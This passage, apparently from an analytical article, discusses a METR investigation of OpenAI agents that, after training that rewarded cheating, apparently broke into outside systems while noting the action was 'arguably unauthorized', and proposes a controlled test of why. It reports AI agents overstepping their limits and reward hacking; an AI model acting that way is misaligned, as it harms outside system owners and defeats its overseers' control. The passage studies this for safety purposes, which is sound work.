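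We can't tell from the agents' written reasoning which of these explanations is right. An agent that writes "this is arguably unauthorized" and then continues may have weighed a real objection and rejected it, or it may equally have produced the sort of remark a person would make at that point, with no effect on what it did next. Even so, the incident is another of Hubinger's easy cases, because the agents recorded their intentions in plain words. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

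METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

A better test would give the same tasks, some of them impossible, to copies of the model from before and after the training that rewarded cheating. Each copy would work with and without the ChatGPT instructions. If only the later copy attacked outside systems, the training probably weakened or overrode an existing restraint. If both copies attacked without the instructions and neither did with them, the setting would be the better explanation. If both attacked with or without the instructions, it would be hard to argue that the model had ever held the value. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI has quarantined the main model. METR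 could not query it, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either.
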